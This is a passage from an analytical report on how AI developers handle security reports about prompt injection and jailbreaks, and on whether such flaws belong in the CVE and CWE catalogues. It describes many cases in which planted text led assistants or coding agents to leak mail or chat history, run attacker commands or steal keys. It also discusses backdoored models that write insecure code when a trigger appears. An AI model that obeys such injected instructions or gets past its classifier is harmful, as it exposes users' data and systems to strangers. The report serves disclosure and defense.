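| Fixed, with a CVE | 3 | The title gives the CVE (Cursor, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot) |
| Fixed, no CVE in the title | 3 | The title includes "Fixed" (all three about Amp Code) |
| Unanswered when published | 1 | Rehberger asked OpenAI about the fix several times and got no update |
| Declined | 0 | No title mentions a refusal |
| Outcome not in the title | 21 | The title describes only the attack |
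| Not a vendor report | 1 | The last post demonstrates an AI virus |

The six fixes are a minimum, since a company may have fixed a flaw without the title mentioning it. Rehberger wrote in Embrace the Red's *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025) that many vendors fixed flaws quickly, some within days, while others ignored his reports for months and a few stopped replying.

Willison read the disclosure notes in the first half of the series and found "an alarming number of cases" in which a vendor hadn't fixed the problem after 90 or 120 days. He thought most of these fixes would have made the tool much less useful. Several posts concern agents that could run any command and contact any website, which is also what users wanted from them. Some vendors who went silent may therefore have decided against a fix without saying so. A company that has decided to keep a feature could tell the researcher,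 so that users could at least learn about the risk sooner.

Counting posts also gives more weight to products with more posts. Four posts are about the coding tool Windsurf, and three each are about Devin, Google's Jules, Amazon Q Developer and Amp Code. Amp's developer made every fix that the table lists without a CVE, so that number depends on how one developer responded to Rehberger.

The ChatGPT report shows that an unanswered report can still lead to a fix. OpenAI let ChatGPT load images from a list of approved web domains, and one of those domains let anyone set up storage and see who had requested a file. Rehberger reported this in October 2024. Embrace the Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*, which he published on August 1, 2025, describes his unanswered questions. Embrace the Red later reported that OpenAI had stopped the attack around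 August 2025. If the fix came just after the post, publication may have sped it up, but Rehberger had already noticed OpenAI changing the feature.

### Consumer assistants and business platforms

Some reports have led developers to fix or protect their products. In April 2025, Tenable reported that a link could open ChatGPT and enter a prompt as soon as the page loaded. According to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface*, OpenAI added protections against this kind of automatic prompt. *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that a crafted link could also make Atlassian's Rovo assistant leak company data, and that Atlassian had fixed the flaw by August 2026.

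In another case, a researcher told OpenAI that ChatGPT had revealed other people's personal and health information. Such a report is difficult to triage because a chatbot can also make up a convincing medical record. Uzonyi (2026), in *URGENT*, calls this the "hallucination–breach ambiguity problem". Engineers have to search their own systems for the record, because asking the model won't settle whether it is real. OpenAI's program reopened the report, gave it the highest priority and paid $2,000.

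PromptArmor, a security company, reported a leak in the website where developers view logs of their OpenAI applications. The site displayed images from addresses in a model's output, even if the developer's own application blocked them. PromptArmor followed up four times before OpenAI's program closed the report as "Not applicable". The company then published the details to warn OpenAI's customers.

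Reports about consumer assistants continued through the autumn of 2026, including one about the leak through ChatGPT's HTML preview, which OpenAI had patched by November. Anthropic had paid Ayush Paul nothing for reporting the leak through Claude's web_fetch tool, saying it already knew about the problem (Willison, 2026). Outsiders can't check such a claim unless the company shows a dated record. Anthropic in effect did so for Guan's sandbox report by telling SecurityWeek about a public code change made a week before he submitted the report.

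Business platforms have had similar flaws. In 2025 researchers from the security company Zenity showed that a malicious support request could make Salesforce's Einstein assistant change customers' email addresses, sending their messages to an attacker. mbgsec, a security blog, lists the ticket as closed after more than 90 days. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in September 2026 another group of flaws exposed customer records through Salesforce's newer Agentforce agents. In October Zenity described an attack on Amazon's platform for running agents. According to The Decoder's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026), one injection could compromise every agent in the same account and region, because the default permissions gave each agent broad access to the others.

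### Replies compared

The table lists the cases with the most detailed public accounts. A dash means that those accounts don't give the detail.

| Product and reporter | Reported | First reply | Change | Payment | CVE or advisory | Days to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT image addresses, Rehberger | October 2024 | No update before publication | Stricter address check | — | — | About 300 |
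| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak), Aim Security | January 2025 | — | Fix on Microsoft's servers | — | CVE-2025-32711 | About 120 |
| Claude Code Security Review, Guan | October 2025 | Asked about credential theft | Blocked a command, added a warning to the documentation | $100 | None by April 2026 | — |
| Gemini CLI Action, Guan and colleagues | — | — | New warnings in the system prompt | $1,337 | None by April 2026 | — |
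| GitHub Copilot Agent, Guan and colleagues | — | Known issue, not reproduced | None announced by April 2026 | $500 | None by April 2026 | — |
| Claude Code GitHub Actions, RyotaK | January 12, 2026 | — | Stricter check on who can start the agent | $4,800, including later reports | — | 4 |
| Claude Code sandbox, Guan | April 3, 2026 | Duplicate | Stricter check on web addresses | — | None | Fixed 3 days before the report |
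| Claude Code GitHub Actions, Microsoft | April 29, 2026 | — | Blocked sensitive files | — | — | 6 |
| Claude Code web tool, Novee | — | — | Fix in version 2.1.163 | — | CVE-2026-54316 | — |
| Gemini CLI, Novee and others | — | — | Stricter trust and command rules | — | Advisory, then CVE-2026-12537 | — |
| Claude web_fetch, Paul | — | Already known | Stopped following links on fetched pages | None | — | — |

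The two fastest fixes after a report were for rules in the harness that didn't work as Anthropic intended. Check Point researchers Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) found that opening an untrusted project in Claude Code could run commands and steal keys. They write that Anthropic fixed these problems too, and that it patched everything they reported before they published. The responses were weaker when a report questioned whether an agent should have a capability at all, such as the review tool's access to commands.

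None of these companies announced retraining a model in response to the report. They changed code, prompts or documentation, even though the attacks worked partly because a model had followed a stranger's instructions. Researchers can give engineers something to repair by identifying the permission or filter that failed, which is how Guan got GitHub to reopen his report.

These cases aren't a fair sample of the reports companies receive. In ten of the eleven rows, the company made some change, before or after the report arrived. By Google's own count, only about one in six AI reports in the first year of its program led to a change. Researchers have little reason to write about a report that a company correctly rejected, and those in private bounty programs may not be allowed to write about theirs.

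Researchers also choose what to emphasize. One stated aim of Rehberger's series *The Month of AI Bugs* (Embrace the Red, 2025) is to draw attention to unresponsive vendors, so the series may make neglect look more common than it is. Novee and RyotaK's employer both sell security testing, which gives them a reason to publish their most alarming findings. Six of the eleven rows concern Anthropic's products, perhaps only because many people test Claude Code and Anthropic lets them publish.

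Most of Anthropic's replies to RyotaK are probably not public. RyotaK had reported around 50 vulnerabilities that let attackers bypass Claude Code's permission system and run commands, but an earlier article by RyotaK covered eight ways to do this, and the June 2026 article adds only a few more.

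## When is "working as intended" a fair answer?

A developer may agree that an attack works but still close the report, saying the product behaved as designed. That answer also implies a judgment that the design is acceptable, which researchers often dispute even when they agree that the behavior matches the design.

### Whom the product has to resist

A threat model sets out which attackers a product must resist and whom its users have agreed to trust. A report falls outside the threat model if the attack requires a trusted party to be hostile. The developer of the hypothetical email assistant would trust the mailbox's owner but not everyone who emails the owner. If a researcher reports that the owner can make the assistant forward every message to a stranger, the developer can fairly close the report, because the owner could do the same by hand. The report about the planted message is valid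 because the owner never chose to trust its sender.

Disputes arise when the developer and the user disagree about who is trusted, so a written list helps. An organization that uses Claude Code can list the code repositories, storage and web domains it trusts. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode's classifier treats any other destination as somewhere data might leak. If an attacker breaks into a listed repository and the agent sends code there, Anthropic can point to the customer's own entry. Documentation can also count against a developer. Anthropic had promised limits on who could start its GitHub agent, so it could hardly reject RyotaK's report that outsiders could start it.

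### The Model Context Protocol dispute

Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol (MCP) as a standard way to connect models to tools such as databases and calendars. An MCP server is a program that offers such tools. In the protocol's local mode, STDIO, the AI application starts the server on its own machine by running a command from its configuration. The application runs any command listed there, even one unrelated to any tool.

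This is safe enough when only the machine's owner can edit the configuration, since the owner can already run any command. In April 2026, OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* described products that let other people edit it. Some AI frameworks let anyone add a server through a web page without logging in. In the coding tool Windsurf, a prompt injection could run an attacker's command without the user clicking anything. OX also got a malicious test entry into nine of 11 public directories of MCP servers.

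OX ran commands on six live platforms. It estimated that up to 200,000 installations were vulnerable and found about 7,000 of them publicly accessible. Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* treats OX's figure of 150 million downloads with caution because automated systems inflate such counts.

OX asked Anthropic to fix the problem in the official software kits for building on MCP, which could block any command that wasn't on an approved list or declared in advance in a manifest. This would protect every product that used the kits. Anthropic declined. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* notes that the only word Anthropic put on the record was "expected". The fuller position, that STDIO is a secure default and that developers are responsible for checking inputs, comes from OX's account of the exchange.

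Other companies gave similar answers, which flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* quotes in order to criticize. LangChain, which makes a framework for AI applications, said application authors have to check untrusted input. The developers of FastMCP, a software library, said STDIO starts a program by design. Google called the problem in Gemini CLI a known issue and planned no fix soon.

Meanwhile, individual products received CVEs. OX lists ten products, though two share a CVE number, probably by mistake. It marks three as patched, one as having a warning and six only as reported. Anthropic could cite this list in its defense, since a web page that lets strangers choose a command is a mistake in that product, but OX can also cite it because so many separate teams made much the same mistake.

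The root fix might also do less than OX suggests. Patch Day Alert describes a reply from the security company ARMO, which argues that STDIO is no more dangerous than `git clone` or `npm install`, which programmers use every day to fetch other people's code. An approved list is also hard to write. Upsonic, one of the ten products, had one, and OX got around it by passing its own arguments to npm and npx, permitted programs that can download and run almost anything. A manifest that fixed the whole command, including its arguments, would be stricter, but developers would have to keep attackers from editing it.

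According to flyingpenguin, Anthropic updated its documentation after OX's first report to advise developers to use STDIO adapters "with caution". A major revision of the protocol followed on July 28. Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the revision shifted more of the responsibility for enforcing security from the protocol to developers and the systems they run. If so, MCP has moved further from the central fix OX wanted.

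### The August exchange over Claude Code

Anthropic gave a similar answer about Claude Code's auto mode. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Johann Rehberger, writing as wunderwuzzi (2026), described an attack in which he planned on Claude being too cautious to run a program that came with a downloaded archive. Claude refused to run it and wrote its own replacement, which accidentally loaded the attacker's file. The attack worked in ten of 15 runs across three setups.

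The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that Anthropic told Rehberger auto mode was working as designed. Rehberger paraphrased the company as saying that auto mode was a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee. Anthropic's exact words aren't public. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* adds that Anthropic closed the report as "Informative" and said the real boundary was operating system isolation together with limits on network access.

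Anthropic doesn't dispute in any of these accounts that the attack was a prompt injection. The reader raised that objection, and Willison agreed and then called the method a "confused environment attack". The label helps explain why Rehberger's result doesn't contradict Anthropic's test, in which 720 injections failed, but it makes no difference to someone whose computer has run a stranger's code.

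Crosley, a developer, thinks Anthropic's answer was honest. A classifier judges one action at a time, and each of Claude's steps was reasonable on its own, so a company that promised to catch such chains would be overpromising. In Recursing's Hacker News thread about the attack, the commenter yeputons argued that it would work just as well in manual mode, or on a person who unpacked a similar archive. Another commenter, kevsim, thought the problem was that auto mode makes people believe they don't need a sandbox, an isolated environment where the attack would have done little harm.

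Anthropic had given users some reason to believe that. Willison quotes Anthropic's Cat Wu as saying in July, "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) featured the result of zero in 720. Rehberger thought Anthropic sent a mixed message by publicizing that number and then treating a working attack as out of scope. Crosley thinks the number and the reply are compatible, but that Anthropic should never have marketed the number as a property of the product.

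### Two researchers' arguments that favor vendors

Joseph Thacker, in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, argues that injection is usually the way an attacker reaches a vulnerability. He roughly estimates that in about 95% of cases, the flaw is what the application lets the model do after an attacker fools it. One of his examples is almost the same as the email report. He would title that bug "Unauthorized Email Sending via AI Agent" and fix it by making the user approve outgoing messages. If the assistant instead leaked the mail by loading an image, he would count that as a separate bug with its own fix, so he objects when programs merge such reports as duplicates.

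Thacker makes an exception for products whose only job is to make a judgment. Suppose a model reads a company's security logs and raises alerts, and an attacker writes text into the logs that makes it ignore a break-in. No permission rule can prevent a missed alert, and having a person check every log would defeat the purpose of the product. Thacker would call that injection a vulnerability in its own right, though he expects developers to reduce the risk as best they can and accept what remains.

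MBG Security's 2025 post *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* goes further, arguing that nobody can fix prompt injection and that each successful injection reflects the vendor's trade-off between an agent's power and its risk. Security teams don't report every new piece of malware to Microsoft or Apple as a vulnerability, because a computer that can run any program can run a malicious one. MBG Security would treat injections the same way and reserve vulnerability reports for flaws in an agent's architecture.

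The malware comparison has limits. For malware to work, someone usually has to run it or leave a hole unpatched, while the email assistant's user only asked for a summary. Under either argument, the vendor still has to answer for the design. A vendor could cite Thacker to reject a report whose only claim is "the model obeyed a stranger", but Thacker would still expect the vendor to explain why the assistant can send mail unsupervised. OX's report was about architecture, so it is the kind MBG Security wants researchers to submit.

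MBG Security also holds that hiding an inherent risk denies users an informed choice. Users can't accept a risk they don't know about, so a vendor that relies on their consent has to show how they gave it.

### Four tests for the answer

The first test is whether the developer documented the trust assumption before the report arrived. Auto mode passes narrowly. At launch, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned that some risk remained and recommended isolated environments. The August announcement repeated the warning and disclosed that the classifier missed 7% of a set of synthetic attacks, but it left out the advice about isolation. Someone who first encountered auto mode as the default may never have seen that advice. For MCP, developers could learn from the specification that STDIO runs a command, but Anthropic added its advice to be cautious only after OX's report, too late for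 teams that had already built products.

"Working as intended" is also a fairer answer if the user could see the danger. Cursor, a coding tool, told OX that the user must accept any change to the MCP configuration, whereas the Windsurf attack needed no action from the user. That makes Cursor's answer better, but a click is weak evidence of consent. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers stopped only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, and about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Real users, however, reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes, which suggests that people look harder when requests are larger and less frequent. Thacker's approval step for outgoing mail could work if the assistant rarely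 needs to send any.

The third test is whether a safer default was available. In the same experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, so returning to manual approval would probably have made most users less safe. A sandbox would have limited the damage from Rehberger's attack. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because users have to configure each new capability. A quarter of interactive sessions already started with permission checks turned off, and many of those users might turn off a sandbox too. That is a fair reason not to impose a sandbox on everyone, but a weaker reason not to offer one prominently to people whose agents read strangers' web pages.

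Anthropic also tightened the default within a week of Rehberger's post, so "working as intended" evidently didn't mean that the design was final. Crosley reports that a version released on September 1 stopped automatically approving some attempts to get around network limits, and made Claude ask before first reading a file outside the project's folders. Anthropic didn't claim in the release notes that these changes would have stopped Rehberger.

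The last test is who could fix the problem with the least effort, and this is OX's best argument. Suppose 200 teams build on the same software kit and each has a 95% chance of protecting its configuration properly. On average, about ten will fail, and the chance that all 200 succeed is roughly one in 28,000 (0.95²⁰⁰). Some failures are therefore a predictable result of the shared design, even if each looks like one team's carelessness. With a safer kit, most teams wouldn't have to get this protection right themselves. But only the product's developers know who can reach their settings page, so a missing login check is still theirs to fix. Anthropic's answer seems fair for that kind of flaw, but it is a much less convincing reason not to offer even an optional restricted mode in the official kits.

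With Claude Code, Anthropic can build and test a sandbox once, while users know which websites and files their work requires. Programmers can reasonably do some of the sandbox setup themselves. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week. Many people who use those apps have presumably never set up a sandbox, so Anthropic will find it harder to tell them that isolation was their job.

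## Can behavioral flaws be catalogued like software vulnerabilities?

People who use a product need a way to find out about a flaw, whatever the developer decides about the report. For ordinary software, they can look it up on the CVE list. Flaws in the harness around a model also fit that list well, and several already have records. The rules don't clearly forbid a record for a jailbreak of a hosted model, but it would fit the list badly because the fields readers rely on most would be empty or misleading.

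### What a CVE identifier does

*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) imagines giving CVE identifiers to flaws in machine learning, and starts with what the identifiers do for ordinary software. If a scanner finds version 2.2.31 of the Apache web server on a company's network, it can look up that version, report CVE-2017-9788 and recommend an update. The US National Vulnerability Database includes only flaws that have an identifier. Federal rules tell civilian agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, and people usually take "known" to mean listed in that database, so agencies have no such duty for a flaw without an identifier.

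An identifier doesn't indicate how urgent a flaw is. Two speakers made this point at a forum the CVE Program (2026) held in July, and one called CVE a naming system. Disagreement about a jailbreak's severity is therefore a poor reason not to give it an identifier. The CVE list can also take many entries. It gained 48,171 in 2025, and Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports a forecast of about 70,000 for 2026.

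### Filling in a record for a jailbreak

Suppose a researcher finds a universal jailbreak of Model A, a chatbot that runs only on its developer's servers. In a test on March 12, the jailbreak gets harmful answers in 180 of 300 tries. After the developer retrains the safety classifier on March 20, it gets them in 2 of 300 tries on the same test.

The program's guide to its record editor, *Using Vulnogram with CVE Services* (2025), lists the required elements as an identifier, the affected products, a description and at least one reference. The CNA rules also require the vulnerability type and recommend naming the fixed version.

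| Field | Entry for Model A | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Model A | The website, the API and other companies' products may have different safeguards |
| Affected versions | Until March 20 | Only the developer knows when a safeguard changed |
| Weakness type | Several candidates | The choice depends on which part of the system the writer blames |
| Fixed version | The service after March 20 | The jailbreak still works occasionally |
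| Description | "A role-play prompt gets past the safeguards" | Too vague to identify the jailbreak, but more detail would help attackers |
| Public reference | The developer's advisory | There may not be one |

The rules let a CNA identify a product by dates, so the version field is less of an obstacle than it looks. But the developer has to supply the dates, because a customer who sees the name "Model A" in both February and April can't tell that the classifier changed in between.

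The fixed-version field is a bigger problem. A record marks each product as affected, unaffected or unknown, and none of these usefully describes Model A after March 20. Marking it "unaffected" would be false, but marking it "affected" would leave out that the rate fell from 60% to under 1%. The field also usually shows customers which update to install, and here they have nothing to install.

The need for a public reference can rule out a CVE record. The record must not be the first public disclosure of a flaw, and a CNA must not assign an identifier to a flaw that nobody intends to publish. If a researcher finds a universal jailbreak in one of the private biological bounties, under a confidentiality agreement, it will normally stay off the list for that reason alone.

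CVE-2024-3303 describes a prompt injection in the programming platform GitLab that could reveal the contents of a private issue. CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page from Luxembourg's computer incident response center, reproduces the whole record. The record lists three ranges of affected versions and the releases that contain the fix. The underlying model may still have tended to follow strangers' instructions, but GitLab's customers could check their version number and upgrade.

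The format for software vulnerabilities only partly fits a flaw recorded for the coding tool Windsurf. An attacker could hide a prompt injection in a file's name, and the record's description says this worked in version 1.10.7, in Write mode, with a model called SWE-1. The structured fields contain only Windsurf's version, so a scanner that reads only those fields will miss the mode and the model. The record doesn't list a fixed version.

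### The CVE Program's rules and guidance on AI

Two of the CVE Program's rules favor recording behavioral flaws. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) can't decide whether to assign an identifier based solely on the type of technology, and the rule explicitly includes AI. If a CNA still can't decide after a good-faith effort, it should assign an identifier so that people can discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue.

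Under a rule on detection, however, attacks that get past detection shouldn't count as vulnerabilities unless, for example, the product explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails. A jailbreak that gets past a safety classifier looks a lot like such an attack. The exception might cover some jailbreaks, since Anthropic lists ransomware among the requests that Fable 5's classifiers should always block. But "ransomware" is a much looser category than the signature of a known virus. And if a developer claims only to block a technique in over 99% of cases, one successful attempt doesn't contradict that claim. The exception also gives developers a reason to be vague about what their classifiers detect.

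The CVE Program set up a working group on AI in August 2024 to sort this out. The group surveyed people about which AI flaws should get identifiers, and the program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2025) for January 22 record "surprisingly mixed results". Two weeks earlier, the Board had agreed on a blog post about the group's findings, as part of a process that it expected to revise as more people commented (*CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, 2025). The post, *CVE ID Assignment and CVE Record Publication for AI-Related Vulnerabilities*, came out on February 18, 2025, according to the Board's February minutes.

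In *No CVE, no problem?*, a post for the security company Zafran, Keller reports that one of the group's early conclusions was that prompt injections that are essentially detection bypasses generally shouldn't get an identifier. Prompt injections that produce a classic security weakness, such as hidden functionality or exposure of personal data, can get one. The hypothetical email report would qualify under this approach because private mail reaches a stranger, but the jailbreak of Model A probably wouldn't. This is close to the view that a leak is a vulnerability whatever mechanism causes it.

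By October 2025 the group had drafted a playbook for organizations that release products containing AI. According to the CVE Program Board's minutes from that month, the group stressed that most problems arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves. Board members still wanted more precise guidance on distinguishing vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits.

Another rule bears on the dispute over MCP, in which OX Security wanted Anthropic to fix a problem in its official software kits and Anthropic held developers responsible. When products are vulnerable because they rely on another product's functionality, each gets its own identifier if there is a secure way to use that functionality, and they all share one if there isn't. Spring and colleagues note that a single identifier for a protocol makes clear that the protocol's designer has to fix the flaw. The separate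 identifiers in the MCP case therefore fit Anthropic's position better than OX's. By the same reasoning, if applications can safely use a model susceptible to prompt injection by limiting its permissions, the flaw could belong to each application that doesn't limit them.

### OpenAI's assignment policy

OpenAI is a CNA for its own products, so it decides first whether a flaw in ChatGPT receives an identifier. The policy OpenAI (2025) published on November 20 excludes "AI model safety vulnerabilities", including jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses, and sends them to other channels. It covers only flaws discovered outside OpenAI's standard internal security processes.

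Under the same policy, OpenAI will generally assign identifiers for software it distributes but generally won't reserve them for server-side issues. This second rule probably keeps more agent flaws off the list than the first. ShadowLeak sent private details from a user's inbox to an attacker, which is a plain loss of confidentiality, not a jailbreak or a hallucination. But the leak took place on OpenAI's servers and OpenAI fixed it there, so a similar report would generally get no identifier. An injection against a coding agent that runs on a customer's laptop could get one, even if the model made the same mistake in both products.

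The rule makes some sense, because most people read a CVE record to find out what to install, and a server-side fix gives them nothing to install. However, the CVE Program says CNAs should assign an identifier if a flaw could cause significant harm or if other parties need to act on it or assess their risk. A company whose staff used Deep Research during the summer of 2025 might well want to check which inboxes it had read. The program also has a tag for records that cover only fully hosted services. Microsoft gave EchoLeak an identifier although customers had nothing to install, and *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) cites the attack with that number.

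OpenAI's refusal doesn't have to be final. If a vendor declines to assign an identifier to a public flaw, or doesn't respond within 72 hours, an organization higher up in the program must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If it does, that organization must direct another CNA to assign the identifier. A researcher with a published leak can use this route, though doing so takes persistence when the vendor has already fixed the flaw.

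Anthropic became a CNA on July 28, 2026. Callahan writes in *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* that its scope covers vulnerabilities in the software, services and open-source projects it develops, maintains or distributes. Including services allows Anthropic to write records about hosted products but doesn't commit it to writing any.

Linux distributor Red Hat uses slightly different criteria. It rates model flaws that attackers could use to block the service, steal other users' data or poison the model through fine-tuning. It treats unexpected behavior that harms none of the usual security properties as an AI safety issue, not a security vulnerability.

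### NVIDIA's argument against records for models

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* makes the most developed case against assigning CVEs to models. It sorts most proposed model CVEs into three groups: flaws in the software that loads or serves the model, supply chain problems such as tampered weights, and statistical properties of models in general, such as memorizing training data or being open to adversarial inputs. NVIDIA doesn't consider the third group vulnerabilities.

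NVIDIA compares the third group to blind SQL injection, in which an attacker extracts data from a database one bit at a time. The database processes each query correctly, and the flaw is in the application that let strangers send queries. NVIDIA argues that a jailbroken model likewise applies its weights as trained, and that the application has failed to detect or limit the hostile input.

It then offers two questions for deciding whether a model needs a CVE:

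- Has the model failed at its intended inference function in a way that violates a security property?
- Is the issue unique to this model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it, or does it only restate a kind of attack that works on all models?

NVIDIA answers no to both in almost all cases, with an exception for models that someone has deliberately poisoned during training. Suppose an attacker publishes a coding model that writes insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. Every copy of that file has the flaw and clean models don't, so people could use an identifier to find exactly which file to delete.

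Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) also proposes cataloguing backdoored models, along with poisoned datasets, and says both fall outside the CVE Program's traditional scope. However, the program's rules let a CNA treat a product as a vulnerability if someone has modified it to be malicious. This would seem to cover a tampered copy of a well-known model, but the rules less clearly cover a model that was malicious from the start.

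NVIDIA's second question is worth asking because an entry saying that Model A is open to jailbreaks would be true of nearly every model and would help nobody. In the Gray Swan competition, one family of nearly identical injections worked against nine models, so a separate record for each model would mostly repeat the others.

The first question is weaker because its answer depends on what "intended inference function" means. Developers spend months training models to refuse certain requests, and they advertise the results, so refusing is part of the intended function. If the function were only to turn inputs into outputs using the trained weights, a model could hardly ever fail at it. NVIDIA also says the CVE definition requires a violation of confidentiality, integrity or availability, but leaves out the broader clause about security policies.

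The absence of a faulty line of code doesn't rule out cataloguing a flaw either. CVE-2004-2761 records a weakness in MD5, an algorithm for making short fingerprints of files. The flaw was in the mathematics, so even every program that implemented the algorithm correctly had it. Spring and colleagues cite it as a precedent for numbering flaws above the level of code.

The SQL comparison is also imperfect because language models have no equivalent of parameterized queries. An application developer can limit the damage from an injection but can't do much about a jailbreak that produces dangerous text. Vendors do treat model-level problems as their responsibility. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* found that over 80% of the policy mentions of data poisoning, model extraction and inference attacks made them eligible, although NVIDIA would keep most extraction and inference attacks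 off the CVE list.

### The case for model-level records

Users of a hosted model can't see when it changes. After a hospital tests an assistant in May, the developer may change the classifier or system prompt by June and keep the same model name. If the change makes an old prompt injection work again, the hospital has no version number to show that it should retest. With a dated public record, it could at least learn that the developer had found a problem and when the assistant's behavior changed.

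Records would be even more useful for open-weight models than for hosted ones. A downloaded file doesn't change, so the version field reliably identifies the model being described. The developer can't repair copies that other people are running, so those people have to act. A record could warn them that one release follows instructions in documents far more often than the next release does. A record of a jailbreak would be much less useful, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away.

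Defenders also need a shared name for each issue. Keller writes that without a common registry, findings are scattered across blogs, code repositories and separate advisories, and suppliers use different labels for the same issue. A common name for the letter-by-letter link trick, which worked on ChatGPT and later on Claude, might have helped engineers check their own products for it. But CVE identifiers are for flaws in particular products, not for techniques that work on several.

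NVIDIA is therefore right that most individual prompts don't belong on the list, because nobody could act on the entries. But it goes too far in treating poisoning as practically the only exception. A measured change in one model's resistance to injection is specific to that model, and a customer can respond by switching versions or removing a permission.

### How many AI flaws are already on the list

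*AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025), presented at the AISec workshop, examined about 128,000 CVEs from 2021 to 2025. AI agents, some proposing labels and others criticizing those labels, sorted the entries into those unrelated to AI, ordinary vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain, and adversarial attacks on AI. The system then matched the adversarial entries to a list of attack types from NIST, the US standards institute.

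| Category | Share of CVEs | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| AI supply chain | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Adversarial AI | 0.52% | 670 |
| All AI-relevant | 1.57% | 2,010 |

Entries about adversarial AI became more common from 2024, but some of NIST's attack types remained underrepresented.

Two-thirds of the AI entries concern ordinary software, which seems to support NVIDIA, but that share depends on what CNAs choose to list as well as on which flaws exist. If OpenAI doesn't assign numbers to jailbreaks or server-side leaks, a study of the list can't find them. Descriptions can also obscure a model's role, as in the Gemini CLI record, which left out the flaw involving prompt injection. Maugeri recommends including full advisories for this reason.

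Mistakes by the classifier could instead push the count up. Over 98% of the entries are unrelated to AI, so wrongly labeling 0.5% of those as adversarial would add about 630, nearly as many as the whole category contains. The rise since 2024 is probably real, given how many more AI products there are, but the exact share is less certain.

### Weakness types for AI

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of mistake, while CVE lists examples of them in particular products. MITRE, the US nonprofit that runs both, has added a few types for AI. One of these, CWE-1427, describes prompt injection fairly well. It covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that makes the model fail to distinguish users' input from the developer's instructions. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* shows that the weakness can enter when someone trains the model, configures the system or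 integrates the model into other software, so people can use the entry without deciding whether the model or the application is at fault.

CNAs now also use the type for ordinary mistakes. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a page in another vulnerability database, includes an August 2026 record for Amazon's Strands Agents Tools. A crafted prompt could pass a setting through one tool to another and skip the step where a person approves code before it runs. The attack starts with a prompt, but the gap in the approval step was a code flaw, which version 0.8.5 fixed.

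CWE-1446 is a category that groups the AI types, introduced in April 2026. MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* lists its four members:

- CWE-1039, poor detection or handling of inputs that someone has altered to fool an automated recognition system.
- CWE-1426, poor checking of what a generative model produces.
- CWE-1427, the prompt injection type.
- CWE-1434, insecure settings for how a model generates its output.

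Writers of CVE records aren't allowed to use CWE-1446 itself, because it is only a heading. For Model A, they could choose CWE-1427 if the prompt confused the model about whose instructions to follow, or CWE-1426 if the main failure was a filter letting the answer through. CWE-1039 might fit if the prompt disguised the request from a classifier. None of the three quite describes a prompt that persuades a model to abandon instructions it had interpreted correctly.

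MITRE acknowledges that attacks on AI are still hard to separate from the weaknesses they exploit. It also plays down the difference that David C stressed between language models and databases. Most CWE entries describe insecure behavior, and in its note MITRE treats data as one more source of that behavior, alongside design, code and configuration. This supports listing behavioral flaws by type, even if individual examples are hard to record.

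### Other catalogues

*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) argues that CVE and CWE suit static flaws in code, and calls for a separate global database of AI vulnerabilities. Palo Alto Networks would rather extend the existing systems, since companies already use them. A separate database could have better fields from the start, but its operators would have to persuade scanner companies and government agencies to use it.

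Several existing catalogues cover parts of the problem:

| Catalogue | What an entry describes | What it could record about the email report |
|---|---|---|
| CVE | A flaw in a particular product | That the assistant leaked mail before a certain version |
| CWE | A type of weakness | That the product had a prompt injection weakness |
| MITRE ATLAS | A tactic or technique that attackers use against AI | How the attacker planted the command and got the mail out |
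| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | A way in which an AI system fails | That the assistant obeyed text in an email |
| Incident databases | An event that caused harm | Nothing, unless someone lost real mail |

ATLAS best suits the link-by-link approach, because a technique can have one name across many products. It has only dozens of techniques, while CVE adds tens of thousands of entries a year. In late 2024, a speaker told the CVE working group about ATLAS's work with NATO and with CISA's joint cyber defense program (CVE Program, 2024). Defenders can use ATLAS to plan tests, but it doesn't show whether a given model currently resists a technique.

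AVID is closer to a catalogue of behavioral flaws. Keller says it is building a taxonomy of AI failures at different stages of development, so it can include failures that involve no attacker. Its main disadvantage is that security teams' tools and patching rules rely on CVE identifiers.

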